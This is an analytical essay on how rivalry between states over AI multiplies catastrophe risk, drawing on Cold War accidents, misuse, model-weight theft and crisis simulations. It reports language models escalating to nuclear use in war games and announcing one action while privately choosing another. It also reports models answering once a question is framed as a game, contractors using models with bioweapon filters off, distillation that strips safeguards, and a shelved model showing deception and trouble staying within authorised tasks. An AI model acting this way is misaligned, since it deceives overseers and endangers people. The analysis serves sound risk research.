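The studies may also miss an AI race, because they use military spending to identify arms races. Two governments could compete intensely over AI with little change in their defence budgets. They could also spend heavily on ships and missiles for reasons unrelated to AI, and a researcher would then find an arms race but learn nothing about AI's contribution.

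The chance of war is only one part of an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Researchers usually count a conflict as a war once about 1,000 people have died in battle, and very few of these wars have killed people on a global scale. If an arms race tripled the chance of war, it would also triple the risk of catastrophe through war, but this doesn't include any effect of rivalry on accidents and misuse.

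Unlike advanced AI, the weapons in these studies, such as battleships, also could not escape the control of the state that built them. If a race between two governments led to a permanent loss of human control without any fighting between them, a researcher using Wallace's method would count it as a race that ended peacefully.

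## Accidents in past technology races

People can become careless when they compete, even if no state is involved and the prize is modest. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers race to publish first and a public archive scores the technical quality of their work. Cold War accidents are closer to great power competition over AI, but they are harder to interpret because nearly every dangerous technology then belonged to one of the rivals.

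### A race among biologists

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The Protein Data Bank stores these structures and scores how well each one fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality. Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as the protein's type and source organism, to predict how many citations the result would receive. They then compared promising projects (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th).

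About 10% of the promising projects turned into a race between teams, compared with 6% of the unpromising ones. Researchers finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality (a standard deviation measures how widely quality varies between structures). The same researcher typically did worse work on promising projects than on unpromising ones, so the gap isn't due only to careless people choosing popular topics.

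Promising proteins might be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to cover as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as projects became more promising, but by less. The difference between the two kinds of researcher was 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein treat as a cautious estimate of the harm from competition.

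They also compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, although they are no more complex on the available measures. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, and the work on them took about two months less and was 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

Finally, in an experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some of them that another team was very probably working on the same thing. Those told about the rival planned to spend 11 months on the project instead of 17, but planned only 3.4% fewer checks. The drop may be small because scientists protect the most important checks when they hurry, or because they don't like to admit skipping them. In a survey with 8,237 responses, scientists in most other fields also planned fewer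 checks when they expected a rival.

The penalty for losing these scientific races is not severe. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams beaten to a result were 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists therefore hurry even when second place is worth nearly as much as first. A government that expects defeat to be ruinous could hurry much more, although it would also have more to lose from a disaster.

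### From lower quality to more accidents

A poor protein structure is not an accident, and later researchers usually improve it. But the loss of quality gives a rough idea of how much competition could raise a failure rate. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and a project fails if its quality falls below some threshold. If competition moves the whole curve down, the failure rate rises by these factors:

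| Failure rate without competition | Quality 0.2 standard deviations lower | 0.4 lower | 0.7 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The same loss of quality has a larger effect on rare failures. With the preferred estimate of 0.4, the failure rate rises by a factor of two to four. The factors in the last row depend heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, and real systems may fail in ways that have little to do with average quality.

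The comparison is also between more and less competitive projects, so it could understate the effect of removing competition altogether. But state rivalry is only part of the competitive pressure on AI companies.

### Hurry in the space race

On 24 October 1960, a new Soviet missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, the Soviets built the missile to counter the American Atlas and originally scheduled its first launch for July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, moved the launch up to 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

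According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the launch team discovered a fuel leak at about the time it finished filling the missile, and it had no procedure for draining the tanks. An electrical fault then burst the seals that kept propellant out of the first-stage engines, so the missile could stay on the pad for only two more days. When someone proposed draining it, Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war. The next day the team ran tests and launch preparations at the same time. Someone reset a switch after the missile's batteries were on, and the second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below it. About 250 people were near the missile, and 92 died. Other counts range from 54, the Soviet government's figure in 1989, to 300.

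Rushing explains the number of deaths better than it does the ignition. The official investigation blamed overconfidence and a design flaw that earlier tests had missed. A slower team might have triggered the same flaw, but with far fewer people nearby. The R-16 flew successfully in February 1961, five months before the original target, so a government that cared only about the missile could have concluded that rushing was worthwhile.

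Large launch-pad accidents also happened without such a rush. In 1980, 48 people died when a Vostok-2M rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk in northern Russia. That type of rocket had flown for 16 years with only one failure in flight.

In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of the first Apollo spacecraft. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, and its hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had considered a faster hatch, but feared that it might open by accident in space. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) describes poor workmanship and weak quality control, but attributes the failure to recognise the danger to complacency after years of successful tests with oxygen. Two days after the Apollo fire, two airmen died in an Air Force oxygen chamber, which suggests that people underestimated the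 danger well beyond the Apollo programme.

There is also some evidence of hurry before the Apollo 1 fire. Flight director Gene Kranz told his staff that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule", in a speech quoted by the American Institute of Physics. NASA's deadline of a moon landing before 1970 came from rivalry with the Soviet Union. But Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that critics asked after the fire whether there really was a race that justified the haste.

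The link to rivalry is stronger for Soyuz 1. In April 1967 cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the spacecraft's parachutes failed and it hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* explains that all three uncrewed test flights had gone badly wrong. But the Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while the United States had completed ten Gemini missions, and Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular flight around May Day. At least three officials objected to the launch, but the majority overruled them.

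None of the three had foreseen a parachute failure, so acting on their specific objections might not have saved Komarov, but more testing might have. According to the official explanation, a pressure difference squeezed the parachute container and jammed the parachute inside. As The Space Review notes, the test flights could not reveal this problem. One spacecraft blew up before re-entry, one never left the ground, and the third had a hole that equalised the pressure. Four drop tests had also missed the fault, but a successful uncrewed flight would at least have tested the parachute under realistic conditions.

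It is still unclear how much political pressure influenced the decision. Vasily Mishin, who led the design bureau, denied that such pressure had caused errors. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, Mishin's notes indicate that Komarov himself pressed to move to crewed flights.

Both countries learned from these accidents despite their rivalry. At the height of the race to the moon, both waited until October 1968 to fly another crew, a pause of about 20 months for the United States and 18 for the Soviet Union.

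### Submarines and anthrax

The Soviet Union hurried to build K-19, its first nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, in response to the American Polaris submarines. In July 1961 one of K-19's reactors lost its coolant, and there was no backup cooling system. Crew members improvised one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. Several other Soviet submarines later had serious reactor accidents. The US Navy reports none, although it was in the same arms race.

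The American submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed, and USS *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with 99. After losing *Thresher*, the navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that requires inspectors to certify every part that keeps seawater out or lets a submarine return to the surface. *Scorpion* had not been certified, and the navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme.

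In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. His account does not suggest that they were rushing to meet a deadline. Rivalry contributed to the accident because it gave the Soviet government a reason to keep a secret weapons programme, without which the laboratory would not have held so much anthrax.

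The American programme ran from 1943 to 1969. It recorded three deaths from laboratory infections and had no known outbreak outside its laboratories. The two programmes differed in size and openness, so their accident rates are not directly comparable, but their histories show that two states in the same rivalry could have very different safety records.

Rivalry can also make accidents worse by encouraging secrecy. Founders Pledge argues that competition leads governments to build secretive bureaucracies. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and after the R-16 explosion they at first refused to tell the hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients. Hiding accidents also prevents other countries from learning from them.

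### Nuclear weapons on alert

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to test two theories of accidents. One holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely with enough training, discipline and backup equipment. The other holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to correct mistakes. Sagan found more support for the second theory than he had expected.

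Several safety failures occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In Montana, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service and improvised a way to launch them without the usual agreement from a second control centre.

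These cases link rivalry to danger quite directly, because the crisis led the Air Force to put more weapons on alert and skip normal procedures. But historians have studied those two weeks more closely than almost any others in the Cold War, and they would probably find more mistakes in quieter periods if they studied them as carefully.

False alarms also happened outside crises. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a Soviet missile attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip did the same. A Senate report counted about 150 false alarms in 18 months, only four of which led commanders to raise the alert level of bombers or missiles. The warning system existed because of the rivalry, but officers caught most of its errors through routine checks.

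### Counting the cases in which nothing went wrong

Famous accidents may make rushing look more dangerous than it is, because people tend to forget the rushed projects that succeeded. The Soviet Union's Voskhod 2 mission, which included the first spacewalk, flew without a fully successful test mission, and its crew survived. Suppose that engineers rush 40 projects and take their time over 10, and that a tenth of each group ends in an accident. Four of the five accidents would happen in rushed projects, even though rushing didn't raise the risk. Investigators also look for haste after a disaster but seldom after a success.

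The next table adds the missing counts. The submarine counts are approximate, and the last two rows compare periods before and after changes in safety practice.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crewed flights: both countries' capsules up to the first moon landing, and the Space Shuttle | 1 of 33 | 2 of 135 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear submarines lost at sea in the Cold War: Soviet and American | 3 of 240 | 2 of 170 | 1.1 |
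| American submarines lost outside combat: 1915–1963, and the rest of the Cold War | 16 in 48 years | 1 in 28 years | 9 |
| Serious accidents with American nuclear weapons: 1950–1968 and 1969–1980 | 31 in 19 years | 1 in 12 years | 20 |

The ratio for spaceflight depends on a single death. If Soyuz 1 had landed safely, the ratio would be zero, and one more fatal flight would have doubled it. Including the Apollo fire would also double it, but the fire happened during a ground test, so a fair comparison would need the number of ground tests. Early spacecraft would also have been less mature even without a race. By January 1986 the American and Soviet programmes had lost 14 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *14 Deaths in U.S., Soviet Space Programs*. Seven of them died on the shuttle *Challenger*, long after the moon race had ended.

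The two submarine fleets lost similar shares of their vessels, but Soviet submarines spent less of their time at sea, so their losses per day at sea were probably higher. The figures also leave out reactor accidents that did not sink a submarine. Even a large gap between the fleets would be weak evidence of rivalry's effect, since both fleets were part of the rivalry. The gap might instead reflect differences in money, training or openness about mistakes.

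The yearly rate of nuclear weapons accidents on the US Department of Defense's official list fell much more, by a factor of 20. Accidents per warhead fell by a factor of more than 30, because the American arsenal was bigger on average in the second period. Since there was only one accident after 1968, the true fall in the yearly rate could easily be a factor of five, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

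Accidents with American nuclear weapons became less common, probably mainly because the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. It began these flights because it feared a surprise Soviet attack, and ended them after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Relations with the Soviet Union also improved in the 1970s, but the rivalry did not end. American submarines became safer during the Cold War too. Practices such as these can change the accident rate by more than most estimates say competition does.

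### Locks, the hotline and luck

Even as they competed to win the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union feared starting a war by accident, and that fear led to some safety measures. In 1962 the United States began to fit electronic locks to nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code. The next year the two countries set up the hotline, because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. If we estimate how much rivalry multiplies risk by counting only the precautions it removes, our estimate will therefore be too high.

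No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. This is good evidence that the designs were fairly safe, but not that the risk was negligible. The two superpowers accumulated roughly 1.5 million warhead-years (one weapon kept for one year) during the Cold War. Even with no detonations in that time, the accident rate could have been as high as two per million warhead-years. At that rate, the 64,000 warheads that existed in 1986 would have had one accidental detonation every eight years on average. Luck could explain part of the record. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single switch may have prevented one of its bombs from exploding.

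### Competition in civil industries

Studies of civil industries give mixed results. Airline accident rates continued to fall after the United States removed controls on fares and routes in 1978, although many people had expected airlines to spend less on maintenance. But *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, had more accidents. Competition that reduces profits could therefore make some airlines less safe, even while better aircraft and training make the industry as a whole safer.

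Nuclear power is perhaps a closer comparison. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) studied American plants that moved from regulated monopolies into competitive electricity markets. It found no sign that safety got worse, and safety may have improved on some measures. One explanation is that a plant earns nothing while shut down, so its owner has a financial reason to prevent problems.

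English hospitals show that the effects of competition depend on its rules. When hospitals competed partly on price in the 1990s, heart-attack patients died at higher rates where hospitals faced more competition. After the government fixed prices and let patients choose in the 2000s, hospitals facing more competition improved faster. A hospital could then attract patients only by offering something better, whereas under price competition it could cut spending on care that patients found hard to judge.

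AI developers may be closer to the first case. Customers can quickly see whether a model is more capable, but they can't easily tell whether its developer has tested it for rare, catastrophic failures. Governments have experts who could examine a model more closely, but if governments mainly reward speed, their involvement would add to the pressure.

### How large the effect could be

Hill and Stein provide the strongest support for a multiplier above 1, because they compare projects by how much competition they attract and try to control for difficulty. If their preferred estimate carried over to accidents, competition would multiply failure rates by two to four. The effect appears smaller, and sometimes absent, in civil industries where regulators are strong or accidents are costly to the company. The Cold War cases show plausible ways for rivalry to cause accidents, but they don't provide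 a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that state rivalry multiplies the risk from a given amount of development by 1 to 3, with about 1.5 as a central guess. This guess is below Hill and Stein's range because commercial competition would remain without state rivalry, and rival governments also pay for precautions. It is based on an analogy with ordinary failures, and could be too low if reduced quality raises the risk of catastrophic failures more than that of ordinary ones.

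Rivalry can also cause more accidents by increasing the number of dangerous projects, as it did with nuclear warheads and anthrax. If it doubled the amount of risky AI development and made each project 1.5 times as dangerous, the hazard would triple. A 5% baseline risk of accidental catastrophe would then rise to about 14%, a multiplier of 2.9.

That calculation does not account for learning from accidents. The loss of *Thresher* led to SUBSAFE, the bomber crashes ended the airborne alert, and both space programmes redesigned their spacecraft after their 1967 accidents. These organisations could still correct their mistakes, which would not be possible after a permanent loss of human control. AI developers can therefore expect similar improvements only if smaller accidents come first and rivalry leaves them enough time to respond.

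## Misuse, theft and military use under rivalry

Rivalry between states could also make it easier for people to use AI for deliberate mass harm. States may steal strong models, companies may publish them to gain influence or catch up, governments may use them to develop weapons, and armed forces may deploy them before the models are ready. How much this matters depends on how much AI helps attackers to begin with, because doubling a tiny risk adds little.

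### How much AI helps an attacker

The best evidence for biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

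So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

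Because the filters were off, the trial is a fair guide to what a novice could have done in mid-2025 with a stolen model or one stripped of its safeguards. It provides little evidence about what experts could do, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Developers' own assessments are more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026),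 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Companies use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, and reaching one does not show how much more likely an attack is to succeed.

State-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks for faster reconnaissance, more convincing phishing and help with malware, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI is dangerous mainly because it lets attackers work faster and more widely at every stage, with fewer people, and less because it finds new software flaws. Such attacks can do great damage, but it is much harder to see how one would kill people on a global scale than how a pandemic would.

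### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) counted one known leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Both sets of weights ended up on the public internet, and neither leak required a foreign spy agency.

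RAND defined five levels of security. Level 3 protects against organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3. If that is still roughly right, a determined state could probably steal a model. Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups as of February 2026, according to Mitchell, but a skilled intruder might leave few traces.

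Criminals and commercial competitors would want to steal model weights even without state rivalry, but rivalry adds attackers with far more money and patience. In July 2026, former US officials told the House Intelligence Committee that AI companies are now prime targets for Chinese intelligence, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The main target may be unreleased models, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues.

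Rivalry also gives governments a reason to pay for better security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies have too little commercial incentive to reach level 5, and that only governments can supply some of what it requires, such as counterintelligence support. Those protections would keep out terrorists as well as spies. But they take a long time to build, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as new facilities. The White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI but, according to Defense One, has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it has for quantum technology.

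A state that steals a model also has good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the advantage away. Theft by a state therefore helps terrorists only if the state guards its copy badly. The theft is more likely to matter because it strengthens the state's own weapons programmes or shrinks the leader's head start, which leaves the leader less time for safety work.

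People can gain dangerous access to AI models without stealing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, with no filters to block dangerous biology. Lapses like this would happen without rivalry too, but rivalry could make them more common by pushing companies to hurry.

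### Open release and copied models

Chinese companies can copy American models through distillation, which is cheaper than stealing the weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much the companies gained.

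Distillation matters for misuse because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. A witness made this point at a House hearing in June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman warned that a rival could release such a copy to the world, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He was warning about what could happen with biological weapons, not reporting that it had happened.

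Distillation also saves money, and companies publish models partly to win customers, so strong models without safeguards would still reach the public, perhaps later, if the United States and China were not rivals. The best open-weight models now trail the frontier by about half a year. If the lag would be 18 months without state rivalry (an invented figure), rivalry gives attackers each new capability a year earlier. Losing that year matters if defenders could have used it to repair software or prepare vaccines. Otherwise, rivalry mainly brings forward a danger that would have arrived anyway.

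A simple formula shows how much wider access could raise the risk. Let *u* be the factor by which AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success, and *f* the share of would-be attackers who can use a strong model without safeguards. The average chance of success is then proportional to 1 + *f*(*u* − 1). The table shows how much the risk rises if rivalry increases *f* to 80%, from either 50% or 10%. The first two values of *u* are Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate and its upper limit, and all other inputs are invented.

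| How much AI multiplies success (*u*) | Access rises from 50% to 80% | Access rises from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Rivalry makes a large difference only if AI helps attackers a great deal and companies would otherwise have kept strong models from them. Both conditions could become true as models improve. But a pandemic would spread to China too, so the Chinese government would then have a strong reason to prevent its companies from publishing a model that could help cause one.

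### Weapons programmes and the Soviet precedent

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a ban failing under rivalry. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded the programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. By the 1980s, tens of thousands of people worked on biological weapons.

The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so neither side could check on the other. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, the former Soviet official who described the Sverdlovsk accident, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe it. They assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. Because the United States could not prove that it had stopped, its restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to stop too. A ban on AI-assisted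 weapons would have the same weakness, since a computer model for designing a medicine can look much like one for designing a poison.

Rivalry does not always push governments towards such weapons. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in the middle of the Cold War. Nuclear weapons already deterred the Soviet Union, and a cheap means of mass killing would have helped weaker countries more than the United States. Some programmes also have little to do with great power competition. Iraq and South Africa ran theirs for regional and domestic reasons.

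AI could help a state programme in different ways than it helps a novice. A government can already hire experts and build laboratories, so the results of Hong and colleagues have little bearing on state programmes. AI might speed up a government's research or let it manage with fewer people, and a smaller programme would be easier to hide. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A programme with a few hundred staff would have far fewer potential defectors.

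The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and argues that AI may increase all three. If AI raised each factor by 25%, the risk would nearly double. The competition multiplier should include only the part of that increase that comes from AI that states would not have pursued without a rival.

Most catastrophes from a state programme would also count as accidents, such as a laboratory leak, or as war, such as an attack on an enemy. The main remaining misuse risk is that someone inside a programme uses its materials for their own purposes. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

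### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces could also deploy AI before they understand how it behaves. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models may shape the assessments and options those humans see. Researchers have therefore put models into simulated crises.

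*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Eight invented countries, all run by the same model, chose among 27 actions over 14 turns. The researchers tested each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. With all five models, the countries built up their armed forces, even when no conflict had begun.

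In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced a planned action and then privately chose one, which could be different. Jensen and colleagues wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to choose one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. They put each question to each model five times.

| Study | Measure | Result |
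|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions | 0–0.2% for four models with safety training; about 7% for one without it |
| Payne | Share of a model's games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 64–86% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear threat or use as a share of answers | 8–23%, of which nuclear use was under 2 percentage points |

The last two rows differ partly because they count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in 27% of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which the models were playing to win a crisis that kept getting worse. Full strategic nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of them a random "accident" built into the game had turned a lesser nuclear action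 into an all-out attack.

In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that believes it must act before its rival gains a decisive lead faces something like a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

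The models' answers are unstable. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though that difference could partly reflect the two countries' actual policies. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), based on a dispute over Greenland, finds that all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models faced the same final decision after the same nine rounds of history, and only the prompt's language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

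The same paper shows a problem with using games as evidence. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that launches missiles in a game may therefore behave differently when it advises a real general. Comparisons with people are also rare. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, but they cite an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

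These experiments are good evidence that an armed force should not rely on a single answer from a language model. They don't show how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war, because human commanders may ignore bad advice and none of the experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Governments might deploy such systems even without a rival, to save money or staff, but rivalry adds pressure to do it sooner and with less testing. However, commanders have their own reasons to reject a system whose advice changes each time they ask.

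An agreement to hold back would be hard to enforce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically in military use. Each side would have to trust the other, as under the 1972 treaty.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies can limit military use of their models in their terms of sale, but a government may reject those limits. Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic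 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

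The government's concern has some merit, because an army is vulnerable if it depends on a model its supplier can change. But punishing a supplier for setting limits discourages other suppliers from setting them. Rivalry with China probably explains only part of the dispute. It makes autonomous weapons more attractive to the Pentagon, but it has less to do with surveillance of Americans, and most governments would resist a supplier's restrictions even if the rivalry were weaker.

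### Whether the evidence supports a number

No study measures how much state rivalry multiplies the risk of misuse, so any figure for that effect is an assumption. Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps novices, and the crisis simulations measured what models recommend, but neither compared a world with rivalry to one without it.

A range of 1 to 2 is reasonable for now. It covers most cases in the table on access, including all those where AI helps attackers no more than Hong and colleagues' upper limit. The true figure could be above 2 if newer models help attackers far more, or below 1 if fear of a rival leads governments to secure models that companies would otherwise leave exposed. The range leaves out escalation between states, which counts as war, and leaks from weapons laboratories, which count as accidents.

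Even the top of the range may add little to the total risk. Suppose the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and misuse accounts for half a percentage point of it. Doubling the risk of misuse raises the total to 5.5%, a multiplier of 1.1. If misuse instead accounts for half of the baseline, doubling it raises the total to 7.5%, a multiplier of 1.5.

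## How much of today's pressure comes from rivalry between states

If the United States and China stopped being rivals tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers and investors. The risk multiplier should therefore include only the pressure that would end with the rivalry. Companies' behavior in 2025 and 2026 suggests that most of the direct pressure on them is commercial. Rivalry with China probably adds risk mainly by making governments less willing to bind every company to a common rule.

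### Safety policies and testing times

Some developers take account of their competitors in their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires for dangerous models if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

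A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous system is already available without safeguards, a second one adds little risk. But the clauses also let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's clause covers both American and Chinese developers. In practice, a Chinese model about six months behind could justify weaker safeguards only on OpenAI's older models, while an American rival could match OpenAI's newest model and so justify weaker safeguards on that one too.

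Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026) that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. That reasoning fits Gan's finding that restraint by one company achieves little. However, a two-month pause could put Anthropic behind OpenAI and Google but would probably still leave it ahead of every Chinese developer. Chinese competition becomes a strong reason not to pause only when the pause would last about as long as Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers.

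The clearest public evidence on testing times is from 2025, when the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that some had less than a week for o3. The newspaper linked the change to competition with American companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient, which may explain part of the difference.

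In 2026 the US government also settled for a shorter review than it had first planned. An executive order that President Trump signed in June asks companies to voluntarily give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the change followed objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

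If a longer review delayed all American companies equally, competition among them would be a weak reason to oppose it. Competition is a stronger reason when the review is voluntary, because a company that refuses can release its model first. Chinese companies would gain from the delay in either case. The objections could therefore reflect rivalry among American companies, rivalry with Chinese companies, and a wish to start earning money sooner.

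### Companies that held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI shelved the model while competing with Anthropic and China, so competition does not always prevent a company from holding back a release.

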